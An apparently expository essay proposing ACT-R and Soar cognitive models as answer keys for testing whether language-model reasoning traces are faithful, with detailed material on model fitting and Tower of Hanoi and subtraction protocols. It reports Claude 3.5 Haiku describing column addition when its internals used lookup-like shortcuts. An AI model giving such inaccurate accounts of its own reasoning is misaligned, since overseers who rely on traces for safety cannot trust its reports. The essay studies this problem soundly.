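# Using ACT-R and Soar models of human thinking to test whether AI reasoning traces are faithful

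## Reasoning traces, faithfulness and models of human thinking

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting each small piece from everything before it. In 2022 researchers found that such models solve multi-step problems more accurately if they write out intermediate steps first, and since 2024 developers have trained models to do this by default. The text a model writes before its final answer is its reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought. The trace may not record how the model got its answer, though people naturally assume it does. On an arithmetic problem, for example, the trace usually reads like a pupil's worked solution, but a model can write out a correct solution, give the correct answer and still have reached that answer another way.

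Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give an example from earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. Lindsey and colleagues traced which components inside the model contributed to its output. Some behaved like entries in a lookup table, covering cases such as a number near 36 plus a number near 60, and others did calculation. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described ordinary column addition with a carry and left the lookup out altogether. Column addition is a perfectly good way to get 95. (The description came after the answer, so strictly it is an explanation on request and not a trace, but a trace written beforehand raises the same doubt.)

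How much the faithfulness of traces matters depends on what people use them for. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that work with chains of thought, and used GPT-4o to sort them by what they claim. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or an argument that the system is safe relied on the trace as an account of the model's internal computation. This was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers. These figures are rough because a language model did the sorting, but the practice is common.

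### Valid, useful and faithful traces

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reports the computation that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation more exactly as a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation, meaning a simplified account that identifies the factors that influenced the output and correctly describes how they affect one another. Each step has to matter; a step is irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. The answer has to depend on the reasoning, which rules out a justification written to fit an answer already settled. The account also has to include every critical cause, though it need not list every multiplication inside the network.

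Barez and colleagues also list soundness, meaning that the steps follow the standards of correct reasoning, but they don't strictly require it because a model can itself reason incorrectly. In an earlier version of the paper, they called a trace faithful only if it was procedurally correct and accurately reflected the model's decision process. The later position is better. If a model always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top, and its trace shows it doing exactly that, the trace is faithful even though the answer is often wrong.

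Trace validity is a separate property from faithfulness. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines a trace as valid when each step is correct under the rules of the domain and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. A reader can check validity from the trace alone, by redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, but can't check faithfulness without knowing something about the model.

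A trace can also be useful, meaning that writing it makes a correct answer more likely. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested whether traces help because they are good derivations. They trained small models from scratch on iGSM, a collection of computer-generated school mathematics problems. The program that generates each problem stores every quantity and what it depends on, so another program can check a trace line by line. The researchers trained one model on traces in which they had shuffled the words in a tenth of the sentences. On the hardest problems it answered 60.1% correctly, against 58.0% for a model trained on clean traces, yet none of its traces passed the check. On the same problems, 31.6% of the clean model's correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of these invalid traces had correct syntax and arithmetic, and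 their errors were in which quantities they used. Puduppully and colleagues point out that none of this measures faithfulness. A model that writes an invalid trace may still have done a sensible computation internally.

Some definitions of faithfulness are based on how information reaches the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the prompt (P) affects the answer (A) through the chain of thought (C), written P → C → A, and unfaithful when a direct path, P → A, bypasses the chain of thought. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) makes much the same distinction between traces that contribute to the computation and traces that rationalise an answer afterwards.

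It matters whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, but that doesn't determine whether the reasoning accurately describes how the model reached the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts a 2024 experiment at New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. The answer may well depend on the dots, but a reader learns nothing from them about how the model reached it. A description can also be accurate without affecting the answer. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had described its lookup table, the description would have been accurate even though the model didn't use that description to compute the sum.

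Researchers disagree about how much the text of a trace means. In the same Quanta Magazine essay, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that traces improve accuracy but need not be faithful, and that much of their text can be removed without loss. Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the researchers behind the iGSM experiments, calls the tokens "mumblings" that may help the model regardless of their content. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds that the company's model reasons as a human would. If Bubeck is right, psychology can help here, because psychologists have spent decades writing down, step by step, how humans solve particular problems.

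### Process models and production rules

Cognitive scientists faced a version of the faithfulness problem long before language models existed. People who think aloud while solving a problem may not be describing how they solve it. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) explains that cognitive scientists dealt with this by coding each remark as an operation, such as comparing two digits, and checking it against an independent record of the process.

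Coding remarks as operations requires some idea of what the operations are, which a process model provides. A process model is a runnable model that specifies the steps a person takes to perform a task, as well as the result. A pocket calculator subtracts correctly, but it is not a process model of a ten-year-old doing subtraction, because it does not borrow, hesitate or make a ten-year-old's mistakes.

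Many process models consist of production rules. A production rule is an if-then rule that fires when its conditions match the contents of working memory, the small store holding the current goal and whatever the solver has in mind. Goldwater (2010), in *Models of Arithmetic*, a set of university lecture slides, uses three rules for a single column of a subtraction:

| If | Then |
|---|---|
| the goal is to process a column, and the top digit is at least as large as the bottom digit | write the difference in the answer space |
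| the goal is to process a column, and the top digit is smaller than the bottom digit | set a new goal, to borrow |
| the goal is to borrow | take 1 from the next top digit to the left, add 10 to this one, and drop the goal |

In 74 − 28, the units digit 4 is smaller than 8, so only the rule that sets the goal of borrowing matches. Once that goal is set, the borrowing rule fires and changes the 7 to a 6 and the 4 to a 14. The writing rule then matches and writes 6 in the units column.

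At this point the model gets stuck in a loop. The conditions of the writing rule still hold after the 6 is written, so the rule fires again. Goldwater fixes this with one rule for starting at the right-hand column and another for moving left, but the model still cannot do 407 − 108, where the next digit is a zero and there is nothing to borrow. Running a program exposes gaps like these, which are easy to miss in a verbal description of subtraction. The lecture draws on a fuller model of children's subtraction by Young and O'Shea (1981). Du Boulay's close copy of that model, written for teaching in *Errors in Childrens Subtraction* (1985), takes sixteen rule firings to solve 74 − 28. Separate rules read the digits, compare them, take 1 from the 7, add 10 to the 4, find the difference, write it and shift left.

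A model at this level of detail also predicts mistakes. In Young and O'Shea's version, the rule that compares the two digits triggers borrowing, and the rule that finds the difference ignores which digit is on top. Without the comparing rule, the model never borrows. It gives 54 for 74 − 28, taking 4 from 8 and 2 from 7, which is a mistake children also make. Psychologists call such a systematic wrong procedure a mal-rule. We can infer more about the procedure from 54 than from the correct answer, 46, because nearly any competent method yields 46.

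### ACT-R and Soar

*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) defines a cognitive architecture as the set of memories, data formats, processes and interfaces that stay the same across tasks. The modeller adds the knowledge, which for subtraction means the rules and the number facts, and the architecture determines how the model uses it. The modeller therefore can't invent new kinds of memory and control to suit each task, as someone writing a fresh program for each one could.

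John Anderson and collaborators, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, built ACT-R to model human behaviour, including how long people take and what they get wrong. *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, 2004) describes modules that work in parallel, including ones for vision, the hands, the current goal and declarative memory, the long-term store of facts. Each module puts its results in a buffer, which holds a single item called a chunk. Production rules can respond only to what is in the buffers. On each cycle, which Anderson and colleagues put at about 50 milliseconds, one rule fires and changes what the buffers hold.

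When an ACT-R model reaches the step 14 − 8, a rule might match the two numbers and send declarative memory a request for the fact that links them. Memory then returns the chunk "14 − 8 = 6" to the retrieval buffer. A number called activation determines how long the retrieval takes and how likely it is to succeed. A second rule matches the returned fact and has the hand module write the 6.

Because ACT-R has bottlenecks of this kind, it can predict how much two tasks will slow each other down. Anderson and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people responded by hand to the position of a stimulus and by voice to the pitch of a tone. On average, the hand task took 279 milliseconds alone and 283 when people did both tasks together, while the voice task took 445 alone and 456 together, so combining the tasks slowed people very little. The ACT-R model gives nearly the same result, because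 each task needs the central rule system only briefly and at a different moment.

Soar has a different purpose. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) presents it as a fixed set of building blocks for AI agents whose abilities approach those of humans, though researchers have also used it to model people. Soar treats thinking as movement through a problem space. The state is the current description of the problem, and an operator is a step that changes the state, such as borrowing or moving one column left. Soar's rules fire in parallel. They propose and compare operators, and after the architecture has selected one, they carry it out.

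Soar reaches an impasse when its rules don't determine what to do next. The Soar manual lists three kinds: no rule proposes an operator, rules propose several operators without sufficient grounds for choosing between them, or Soar has selected an operator that no rule can fully apply. Soar responds by creating a substate, a subordinate problem whose aim is to resolve the impasse, and works on it with the same machinery. For example, a subtraction agent that has selected "borrow" and finds a zero in the next column could work out in a substate that it must go one column further. When the substate returns a result, it disappears, and a learning process called chunking turns the reasoning that led to the result into a new rule, so the next zero causes no impasse. A chunk in Soar is therefore a learned rule, while in ACT-R it is an item of memory. *A primary analysis of the Soar architecture*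 (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 1991) also uses multi-column subtraction as a worked example.

In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) describe ACT-R as solving the problem of using a limited memory under time pressure, and Soar as solving the problem of recovering from a specific failure without repeating the same search. Laird, comparing the two, notes that ACT-R has only a few buffers to work in, so a model often has to store an intermediate result in declarative memory and retrieve it later. Soar puts no limit on working memory, so it keeps the result there. Two models of the same child doing the same sum can therefore list different steps and both arrive at 46. An agent built in Soar also doesn't learn like a person by default, because it can use a new rule after a single experience. When Laird's group wanted to model human skill learning closely,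 they had to change the architecture so that rules needed repetition.

According to Laird, rules in both ACT-R and Soar can read the contents of working memory but not the activation values that determine which memory is retrieved. An ACT-R model that described its own thinking could therefore report which fact it had retrieved, but it could only infer why it had retrieved that fact rather than another, from something like the speed of the retrieval. Gaps are to be expected in such a system's account of its own thinking, even though its modellers can see the whole computation.

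### Whose procedure?

The proposal is to use process models as an answer key for reasoning traces. A researcher picks a task for which psychologists have a detailed, tested model and runs the model on a set of problems to get a reference sequence of steps for each one. The researcher then gives the same problems to a language model, compares its trace with the reference step by step, and treats mismatches as signs that the trace is unfaithful. Part of the attraction is that a list of expected steps might show which parts of the trace the language model relied on. As *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* observes, a test that cuts a trace short and checks whether the answer changes evaluates the trace as a whole and cannot show this.

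The scheme requires the true procedure to be known, which in one sense means that psychologists know how people do the task. ACT-R and Soar models offer this knowledge at their best, but it isn't enough to show how a language model does the task. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 would have passed a check against a process model of schoolroom addition, because it described what people do, but it was wrong about what Haiku did. A language model that used a nonhuman method and described it accurately would fail the same check. Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, including worked sums, so we should expect their traces to look human whatever method they use.

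It can also mean that the experimenter built the procedure in by using it to generate the problems or the training traces. In iGSM, for example, the checking program has the exact quantities and dependencies that a correct solution uses. That is enough to decide whether a trace is valid, but not whether the model followed the procedure. The model trained on shuffled traces shows how well a model can do without ever writing a correct derivation.

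It can also mean that someone has found out how the language model under test computes its answers. Only this meaning bears directly on faithfulness, because faithfulness is a relation between a trace and the computation of the model that wrote it. It is also the hardest of the three to achieve. Nwadike and colleagues note that the developers of many leading models share neither the weights nor the internal activations, so outside researchers can't inspect them.

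Evidence about people, or about a procedure that an experimenter built in, can still count for or against the proposal, but it needs a further argument to connect it to the AI model's own computation. It therefore makes sense to sort the evidence by what it is about. For example, a close fit between an ACT-R model and data from a classroom of children is evidence about the children.

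## How a cognitive model is fitted to human data

A process model of subtraction starts as a guess about what pupils do. Fitting turns that guess into numerical predictions that a researcher can compare with what pupils did. The comparison determines how far we should trust the model as a reference procedure, the sequence of steps that a researcher checks a trace against. Modellers usually analyse the task, write rules and run them, then compare the output with people's times, errors and order of steps. Next, they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that the theory leaves open, and ideally test the result on new data.

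### From a task to a running model

The modeller analyses a task by dividing it into operations and deciding what the solver already knows. *Understanding ACT-R* (Whitehill, 2013) gives six production rules for adding numbers column by column. One rule moves to the next column, another writes a column's sum if it is below 10, and another writes the units digit and carries a 1 if it isn't. The rules only work if the solver can already add single digits. Whitehill notes that a pupil may have memorised 6 + 3 = 9 or may count up on their fingers, and counting would need further rules.

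Response times can help settle which it is. In *Modeling paradigms in ACT-R*, Taatgen, Lebiere and Anderson describe alphabet arithmetic, in which people solve problems such as D + 3 = ? (the answer is G). At first, response times rise linearly with the number added, as expected if people count through the letters. With practice, the times stop depending on that number, which suggests that people now remember the answers. An ACT-R model can reproduce this change because it stores each solved problem as a chunk and can later retrieve it instead of counting. Since the method changes with practice but the answer doesn't, a reference procedure for this task would have to specify how much practice the person has had.

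The modeller then runs the rules on the same problems that people solved. Gall and Frühwirth (2017), in *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R*, describe validation as performing the same experiment on humans and on the model and comparing the data. Each run produces a timed log of rule firings, retrievals and key presses. ACT-R adds random noise when it selects memories and rules, so results can vary between runs, and modellers run the program many times to see what it typically does.

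Taatgen and colleagues give an example of such a comparison. Participants managed a simulated sugar factory, choosing each day's workforce to keep output at 9 tons. The output was twice the workforce minus the previous day's output, give or take a ton. People made 8 on-target decisions in the first 40 trials and 15 in the next 40. A model that stored each day as a chunk, and reused the workforce from the most active similar day, made 9 and 14. Two pairs of numbers are weak evidence, but the model also accounts for how participants improved without being able to explain afterwards how workers and output were related, because it too improves without a rule for that relation.

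### ACT-R's memory equations

Since every rule firing takes the same 50 milliseconds or so, much of the variation in ACT-R's predicted times comes from memory. Four equations cover it, in the form that Anderson and colleagues give:

- Activation: A = B + Σ WⱼSⱼ
- Base-level activation: B = ln(Σ tₖ^(−d))
- Retrieval time: T = F · e^(−A)
- Probability of retrieval: P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s))

| Symbol | Meaning | Usual value |
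|---|---|---|
| A | activation of a chunk | the model computes it |
| B | base-level activation, which depends on how often and how recently the model has used the chunk | the model computes it |
| Wⱼ | weight of item j in the current goal | 1 divided by the number of such items |
| Sⱼ | strength of association between item j and the chunk | S − ln(fan), where fan is the number of facts linked to item j and S is about 1.5 to 2 |
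| tₖ | time since the kth use of the chunk | in seconds |
| d | decay: how fast the effect of a past use fades | 0.5 |
| T, F | retrieval time, and the latency factor that converts activation into time | F varies between models |
| P, τ | probability of retrieval, and the threshold that activation has to exceed | τ varies between models |
| s | amount of noise in activation | about 0.25 to 0.4 |

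Suppose someone used a fact 10 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago, with d = 0.5, F = 1 second and no added activation from the current goal. The fact's activation is ln(10^−0.5 + 100^−0.5) = ln(0.316 + 0.1) = −0.88, so the retrieval time is e^0.88, or about 2.4 seconds. Another use one second ago would reduce the retrieval time to 0.7 seconds, while another 100 seconds without use would increase it to 6 seconds.

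The probability of retrieving the fact depends heavily on the threshold, τ. With s = 0.4, it is about 58% when τ = −1 but under 1% when τ = 1, so with the higher threshold the model would almost never produce the 2.4-second retrieval. Anderson and colleagues report a general relation between the two most variable parameters, F = 0.35e^τ, so a modeller who uses this relation has to choose only one of them. Under it, F = 1 corresponds to a threshold of about 1.

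The equations can be applied to a memory experiment by Pirolli and Anderson (1985). Participants learned sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" and practised recognising them for ten days. Each person and each place appeared in either one sentence or three. A person or place that appears in more sentences has a larger fan, so its association with each sentence is weaker. If both the person and the place appear in three sentences instead of one, the equations predict that activation is 0.73 lower and that retrieval takes about twice as long at the same level of practice.

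Anderson and colleagues took S, W and d from earlier work and estimated only F, at 890 milliseconds, and a constant of 597 milliseconds for reading the words and pressing a key. The predicted times correlated with the observed ones at 0.986. Estimating F and the constant did not raise this correlation, because they only scale and shift the predictions, which leaves a correlation unchanged.

ACT-R chooses between competing rules in a similar way. Each rule has a utility, a number that reflects how often the rule has led to success and how long it took. ACT-R adds noise to each utility and fires the rule with the highest total.

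### Adjusting the parameters

The simplest method is to change a parameter by hand, run the model again and see whether its averages come closer to people's. *Basic Parameter Estimation Techniques*, a textbook chapter, describes an automatic version, in which a program calculates the gap between predictions and data as a single number and adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce it. This requires only a model that runs and some group averages. The field mostly fits models this way. Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*, looked at 15 ACT-R journal papers from the previous two years and found that all of them judged fit by how close predictions were to data, typically using a correlation or a mean squared error.

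But averages can mislead. Stocco and colleagues cite a comparison of three ACT-R models of how people parse sentences, in which one model fitted the group data best but another consistently fitted the individuals better. A reference procedure based on the group averages would have been wrong about those individuals. Outliers can also distort an average. One very slow response raised a participant's mean from 10.9 to 18.4 seconds.

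Stocco and colleagues recommend likelihood instead. The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability (for continuous data, the probability density) of the observed data under the model with those values. Computing it requires either a formula for the probability of each response or many simulated runs. Their example is a 64-trial game in which people guess whether a hidden number is above or below 5, and the experimenters fix the wins and losses in advance. The model retrieves a memory of an earlier guess, then repeats that guess if it won and makes the opposite guess if it didn't. Stocco and colleagues ran the model 5,000 times at given values of decay and noise to estimate the probability of one participant's rate of repeating a guess. They then searched for the values that made this rate most probable.

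The search gave a decay of 0.47. Fitting the rates after wins and after losses separately gave a decay of 0.12 for the same participant. The participant tended to switch after winning and stay after losing, which the model can't reproduce well with any settings. In such a case, we can learn little about the person's memory from the best-fitting decay.

Modellers can also use likelihood to compare different procedures on a common scale. For a second participant, the memory model had a log-likelihood of −35.65, where higher is better and random guessing scores −44.36. A rival model used two competing rules, whose utilities changed with wins and losses, instead of memories of particular guesses. It scored −30.11, which means the data are about 255 times as probable under the rival model as under the memory model.

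For the first participant, the memory model scored −45.88, which is worse than guessing. Adding a third parameter raised the score to −43.32, and Stocco and colleagues conclude that this gain justifies the extra complexity, based on AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalise additional parameters. But guessing, which has no parameters, beats both versions on both criteria. Its AIC is 88.7, compared with 92.6 for the three-parameter version and 95.8 for the two-parameter version (lower is better). The best of the candidate models can therefore still describe a person's behaviour poorly.

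Trying every combination of parameter values soon becomes slow, and *Capturing Dynamic Performance in a Cognitive Model* (2022) also calls such sweeps statistically suboptimal. Approximate Bayesian computation can fit models too complicated to have a likelihood formula. *Inferring Cognitive Models from Data using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2016) applies it to models of people using computers, and Kangasrääsiö, Jokinen and colleagues (2019) apply it to cognitive models more generally in *Parameter Inference for Computational Cognitive Models with Approximate Bayesian Computation*. A program simulates behaviour under many parameter settings and favours those whose output resembles the real data and whose values are plausible given earlier research. The researcher has to supply a measure of resemblance and a prior, which states how plausible each value was beforehand. The result is usually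 a range of plausible values instead of a single best one. In *Using neural networks to create fast and reusable likelihood functions*, Fisher, Curley and Stevens (2023) reduce the computation by training a reusable neural network to approximate the likelihood of an ACT-R model of visual search.

A prior can change the parameter estimates considerably. In the three-parameter memory model, one parameter is a person's characteristic rate of forgetting. An earlier study found that this rate averaged 0.283 in 50 young adults, with a standard deviation of 0.062. The first participant's best-fitting value was far below that average. Using the earlier results as a prior changed the estimate to 0.19. The estimate of a second parameter, which governs the benefit of spacing out practice, then fell from 0.87 to 0.04, because a change in one parameter can compensate for a change in another.

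### Following a person step by step

Model tracing uses the intermediate steps in a task, whereas the methods so far evaluate a model by its answers and response times. It comes from cognitive tutors, programs based on ACT-R that teach subjects such as mathematics. As Stocco and colleagues describe it, the program forces the model to make the same choice as the student and then predicts the student's next choice.

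In the 74 − 28 example, if a pupil writes 6 in the units column, the tutor can match this to the borrowing rules, change the 7 to a 6 in the model's copy of the problem and expect a 4 next. If the pupil writes 4, the tutor can match it to the mal-rule of always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger, and should expect a 5. This works only if the pupil writes down intermediate steps and the tutor has rules for common mistakes as well as for correct work. Model tracing is the existing method closest to the proposal to check a language model's trace against a process model. However, a tutor only has to predict the next step well enough to give useful help, and it can do that even if the pupil doesn't use the model's rules to get from one step to the next.

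Eye movements can show some of what happens between written steps or key presses. Anderson and colleagues tracked the eyes of 16 people who spent two days learning to identify aircraft on a simulated naval radar screen. Their ACT-R model divided its time between the radar, the information boxes and the menu much as the participants did, particularly while gathering information about an aircraft. But 51% of the participants' eye movements went to parts of the screen with no information or off the screen, and the model makes no such movements. The researchers excluded these and compared the rest with the model's.

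Researchers can also check a model against brain scans. In an experiment by Qin and colleagues (2003), which Anderson and colleagues describe, people learned an artificial form of algebra and had brain scans on the first and fifth days. The researchers used the times at which each buffer in the ACT-R model was in use to predict the signal in the matching brain region. For the retrieval buffer, the model correctly predicted a stronger signal on problems with more steps. It also correctly predicted a weaker signal after practice, because the estimated time per retrieval fell from 650 to 334 milliseconds.

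The theory's predictions were less accurate for the basal ganglia, which ACT-R associates with rule firing. Rules fire at a roughly constant rate, so the signal should have stayed level, but it rose on the first day. The scanner also took a reading only every 1.5 seconds, long enough for 30 rules to fire.

A hidden Markov model is a statistical method that can extract more information from such data. It treats thinking as a series of unseen states, each of which makes certain observations likely and tends to lead to certain other states. Weaver, in a thesis proposal on ACT-R, points out that ACT-R itself has this form, with many states, only a few of which researchers can observe. The method can be applied to brain data to estimate when a person moved from one stage to the next, for example from reading an equation to transforming it. It requires enough recordings to identify the pattern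 typical of each stage, and it detects only whole stages, each of which may involve many rules.

### Why new data count for more than a close fit

Anderson and colleagues say that most tests of models in psychology are "postdiction": researchers estimate a model's parameters from data they have collected, then judge the model by how well it fits the same data. A model with enough freedom can pass such a test even if its procedure is wrong. Fixing parameters in advance removes some of that freedom, and *Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation*, another textbook chapter, lists earlier applications of a model as one source of values. Restricting fitted parameters to psychologically plausible ranges removes less freedom. *ATIM* (2026), an ACT-R-based model of how long operators in nuclear control rooms take over an action, does this, but its ranges only set minimum values.

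Modellers can also change a model's rules to fit the data. AIC and BIC penalise a model for parameters such as decay and noise but, as Stocco and colleagues note, not for rules or chunks. A modeller can therefore add a rule to capture an awkward result without increasing the penalty.

Anderson and colleagues tried to limit both kinds of freedom in their radar model. Of the eleven settings they list, they estimated only two from the data: the retrieval threshold and the time it takes to understand a term on the screen. They also gave the model the participants' instructions in simplified English, rather than writing the rules for the task by hand. General-purpose rules for following instructions gradually turned these instructions into rules for the task. With practice, the model's time between the last two key presses fell from 1.74 seconds to 0.30, and the participants sped up similarly.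 The test was still not a pure prediction, because the two estimates came from the same experiment and the researchers assumed that the model remembered its instructions perfectly.

Parameters don't always carry over from one task to another. Meghdadi, Duff and Demberg (2026), in *Integrating language model embeddings into the ACT-R cognitive modeling framework*, model how much faster people recognise a word such as "ski" after seeing a related one such as "snow". They took decay and latency values from an earlier model of word recognition that didn't involve related words, and tuned only the maximum strength of association. They tuned it on the data they wanted to explain, which makes the test easier to pass, but little else in the model could be adjusted. The decay value they borrowed was 0.15, while ACT-R's usual value is 0.5. In the worked example above, that change alone would cut the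 retrieval time from 2.4 seconds to 0.84. Whitehill complains that important parts of ACT-R's definition, including how decay works, vary between publications without explanation.

A stricter approach is to measure people on one task and predict what they do on another. Liu and Demberg (2026), in *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R*, did this for atypicality inferences. If someone says of Mary's visit to a restaurant, "She ate there!", a reader may conclude that Mary doesn't usually eat at restaurants, since otherwise the remark would be pointless. The model's persistence parameter determines how long a reader keeps looking for an interpretation that makes sense of the remark. Liu and Demberg set it from each person's score on Raven's Matrices, a test of completing visual patterns. They set the starting preferences for each story from ratings and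 a language model's estimates.

The model improved predictions of which of the 193 participants would draw the inference, without any training on the inference task. The researchers chose the range of persistence values after pilot simulations. The result is still better evidence for the model than a closer fit achieved by tuning persistence to each person's answers, because the Raven's scores could easily have failed to predict anything.

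### Testing Soar models

Soar makes fewer predictions about time. Anderson and colleagues note that it shares ACT-R's estimate of about 50 milliseconds per cycle, so a modeller can estimate time by counting cycles, but Soar has no general counterpart to the way activation sets retrieval times in ACT-R. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) describes an ACT-R model and a Soar model of the task with the hippie in the park. The ACT-R model takes longer on people and places with more associations because each association is weaker. The Soar model simulates the delay by requiring extra decision cycles when several memories match. Because the modeller wrote this delay into the Soar model, finding it in the output is not evidence that the model is right.

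Researchers fitting Soar models therefore have to rely more on the order of steps and on errors. They can compare the operators the model selects with what a person writes, or with a think-aloud protocol, which records what the person says while working. They can also test the model's impasses. If a subtraction model reaches an impasse at the zero in 407 − 108, it predicts that pupils will hesitate or make mistakes there more often than on 74 − 28. Speed of learning is a weaker test, because Soar by default learns faster than people do.

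This kind of evidence doesn't show how long each operation takes, but a language model's trace has no human response times to compare anyway. A trace and a Soar model both give an order of operations, so Soar's lack of timing predictions matters less here than it would in psychology.

### What "well validated" can mean

Any claim that a model is well validated should specify the level of detail at which it was tested. In the radar task, the researchers measured the time between two key presses, about 1.74 seconds. The model divides this interval into goals and retrievals, including 150 milliseconds for three rules to fire in a row, but nobody measured those firings. A different set of rules that took the same total time would fit equally well. Anderson and colleagues expect many readers to be uneasy about the distance between such measurements and the goals they attribute to people, and say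 they are "uncomfortable too."

It seems fair to call a process model well validated if it predicts the errors, times and order of visible steps for new people or new problems, with most of its parameters fixed in advance. It should predict both individual and average results, and do so better than guessing and serious competing models. None of the models described here meets the whole standard. The radar model comes close on times but was tested on averages, and Liu and Demberg's model predicts individuals' results, but only their final interpretations.

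Even a model that met the standard would be well validated only for operations that leave a mark on paper, change the answer or take long enough to show up in the timing. For subtraction, that could justify saying that a group of pupils borrow before they write the units digit, but not that they solve 74 − 28 in sixteen rule firings, as du Boulay's model does, rather than twelve.

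## Evidence from people: the Tower of Hanoi and column subtraction

The Tower of Hanoi and column subtraction are obvious candidates for the proposal because psychologists have studied both for decades and built runnable models of how people do them. People who solve the Tower of Hanoi efficiently all make the same moves, so researchers have had to infer their procedures from when they pause and what they say. In subtraction, researchers have learned most about people's procedures from their wrong answers.

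### Several ways to make the same seven moves

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a tower of disks, each smaller than the one below it. The solver has to move the tower to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The solver must move all the smaller disks to the spare peg before moving the largest, then move them all again to put them on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one. The shortest solution takes 7 moves for three disks, 15 for four and 31 for five.

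In 1975 the psychologist and computer scientist Herbert Simon described several strategies for solving the puzzle. A solver can memorise the moves. With recursive subgoaling, the solver starts from the largest disk that is out of place and works down through whatever is in its way. With a perceptual strategy, the solver looks at the pegs afresh before each move and so has little to remember. The solver can also follow a mechanical pattern, moving the smallest disk on every other move, always round the pegs in the same direction, and in between making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk.

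Suppose three disks start on peg A and have to reach peg C. In the mechanical pattern, disk 1, the smallest, moves from A to C to B and back to A.

| Move | Recursive subgoaling | Fixed cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 must go to C, so 2 must go to B, so **1 goes to C** | **1 goes to C**, the next peg in its cycle |
| 2 | **2 goes to B**, as planned | only legal move without disk 1: **2 goes to B** |
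| 3 | 3 must go to C, but 1 is there, so **1 goes to B** | **1 goes to B** |
| 4 | **3 goes to C** | only legal move without disk 1: **3 goes to C** |
| 5 | 2 must go to C, but 1 is on top of it, so **1 goes to A** | **1 goes to A** |
| 6 | **2 goes to C** | only legal move without disk 1: **2 goes to C** |
| 7 | **1 goes to C** | **1 goes to C** |

The agreement holds for any number of disks. If the pegs are arranged in a circle, so that A leads to B, B to C and C back to A, then moving a tower from A to C is one step backwards. Recursive subgoaling moves the smaller tower forwards from A to B, moves the bottom disk to C, and then moves the smaller tower forwards again from B to C. Both transfers of the smaller tower go the same way, so if the smallest disk keeps to one direction during each of them, it keeps to that direction throughout. The smallest disk keeps to one direction in a one-disk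 tower, so it does in a tower of any height. Its first move is to the destination peg if the number of disks is odd, and to the spare peg if it is even.

The strategies differ in what the solver has to remember and in which starting positions they can handle. Someone who knows only the cycle will usually fail if the disks start scattered across the pegs, while recursive subgoaling works from any legal position. But nobody can tell from seven correct moves which strategy the solver used, whether the solver is a person or a language model.

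### A learner whose moves hardly changed

In 1979 Yuichiro Anzai and Simon published a think-aloud protocol of a woman who worked on the five-disk puzzle for 90 minutes without being taught a method. They concluded that she used four strategies in turn. At first she searched, avoiding obviously wasteful moves such as moving the same disk twice in a row. Next she named intermediate goals, such as getting disk 4 to peg B. Then she set subgoals recursively for single disks. Finally she did the same for whole towers, so that to move three disks she would first move the top two.

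*Rule Acquisition Events in the Discovery of Problem Solving Strategies* (VanLehn, 1989) analyzes the same protocol line by line. The solver's first move was a mistake, but practically all her later moves were optimal, so the evidence that she learned anything is in her pauses and remarks. On most moves she did little more than name the move. In all three of her complete solutions, she said more almost only on moves 1, 5, 9 and so on.

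VanLehn explains this pattern with three rules. The solver never moves the same disk twice in a row, makes the only sensible move if that leaves just one, and puts the smallest disk on the second smallest whenever possible. These rules determine three of every four moves, so the solver only has to think about the remaining one. They account for 95 of her 130 moves without any subgoals, so she probably used recursive subgoaling on only a minority of moves, even after discovering it. She might have used a single memorised three-move routine instead of the rules, and VanLehn says the protocol isn't enough to tell which she used.

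The other 35 moves required six more rules, three of which she seems to have learned during the session. Together, the rules match 96% of her moves and stated goals, by a formula VanLehn calls ad hoc. The fit is very close, but it is postdiction because VanLehn wrote the six rules after reading the protocol.

After discovering recursive subgoaling, she still sometimes went back to an older rule. Twice she began to use it and caught herself, and on four other moves she used it without noticing. Near the end she worked through one move using the single-disk and whole-tower versions side by side and said, "It's just like moving four, isn't it?" A process model that assigned her one strategy per solution would be wrong about many of her individual moves.

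*Tower-noticing triggers strategy-change in the Tower of Hanoi* (Ruiz and Newell, 1989) compares her protocol with those of two other people. One of them discovered recursive subgoaling during his first solution. The other solved the five-disk puzzle five times without discovering it, although he planned ahead six times. The two people who discovered the strategy had paid attention to small towers within the larger one while planning, and the third had not. Ruiz and Newell built a Soar model in which noticing these towers leads to the new strategy. They added the noticing rules by hand at the point where each person began to notice towers, so the model explains how noticing leads to the strategy but not when people start noticing.

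The two analyses use the same woman's protocol but disagree about how she came to use recursive subgoaling. Ruiz and Newell say that it appeared suddenly, within one move, and that noticing towers triggered it. VanLehn says that she began with a rule that covered only one case, generalised it each time it failed, and started to think in towers only later. Both models reproduce much of what she did, and even this unusually clear protocol doesn't settle how she came to use the strategy.

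### The dispute over the goal stack

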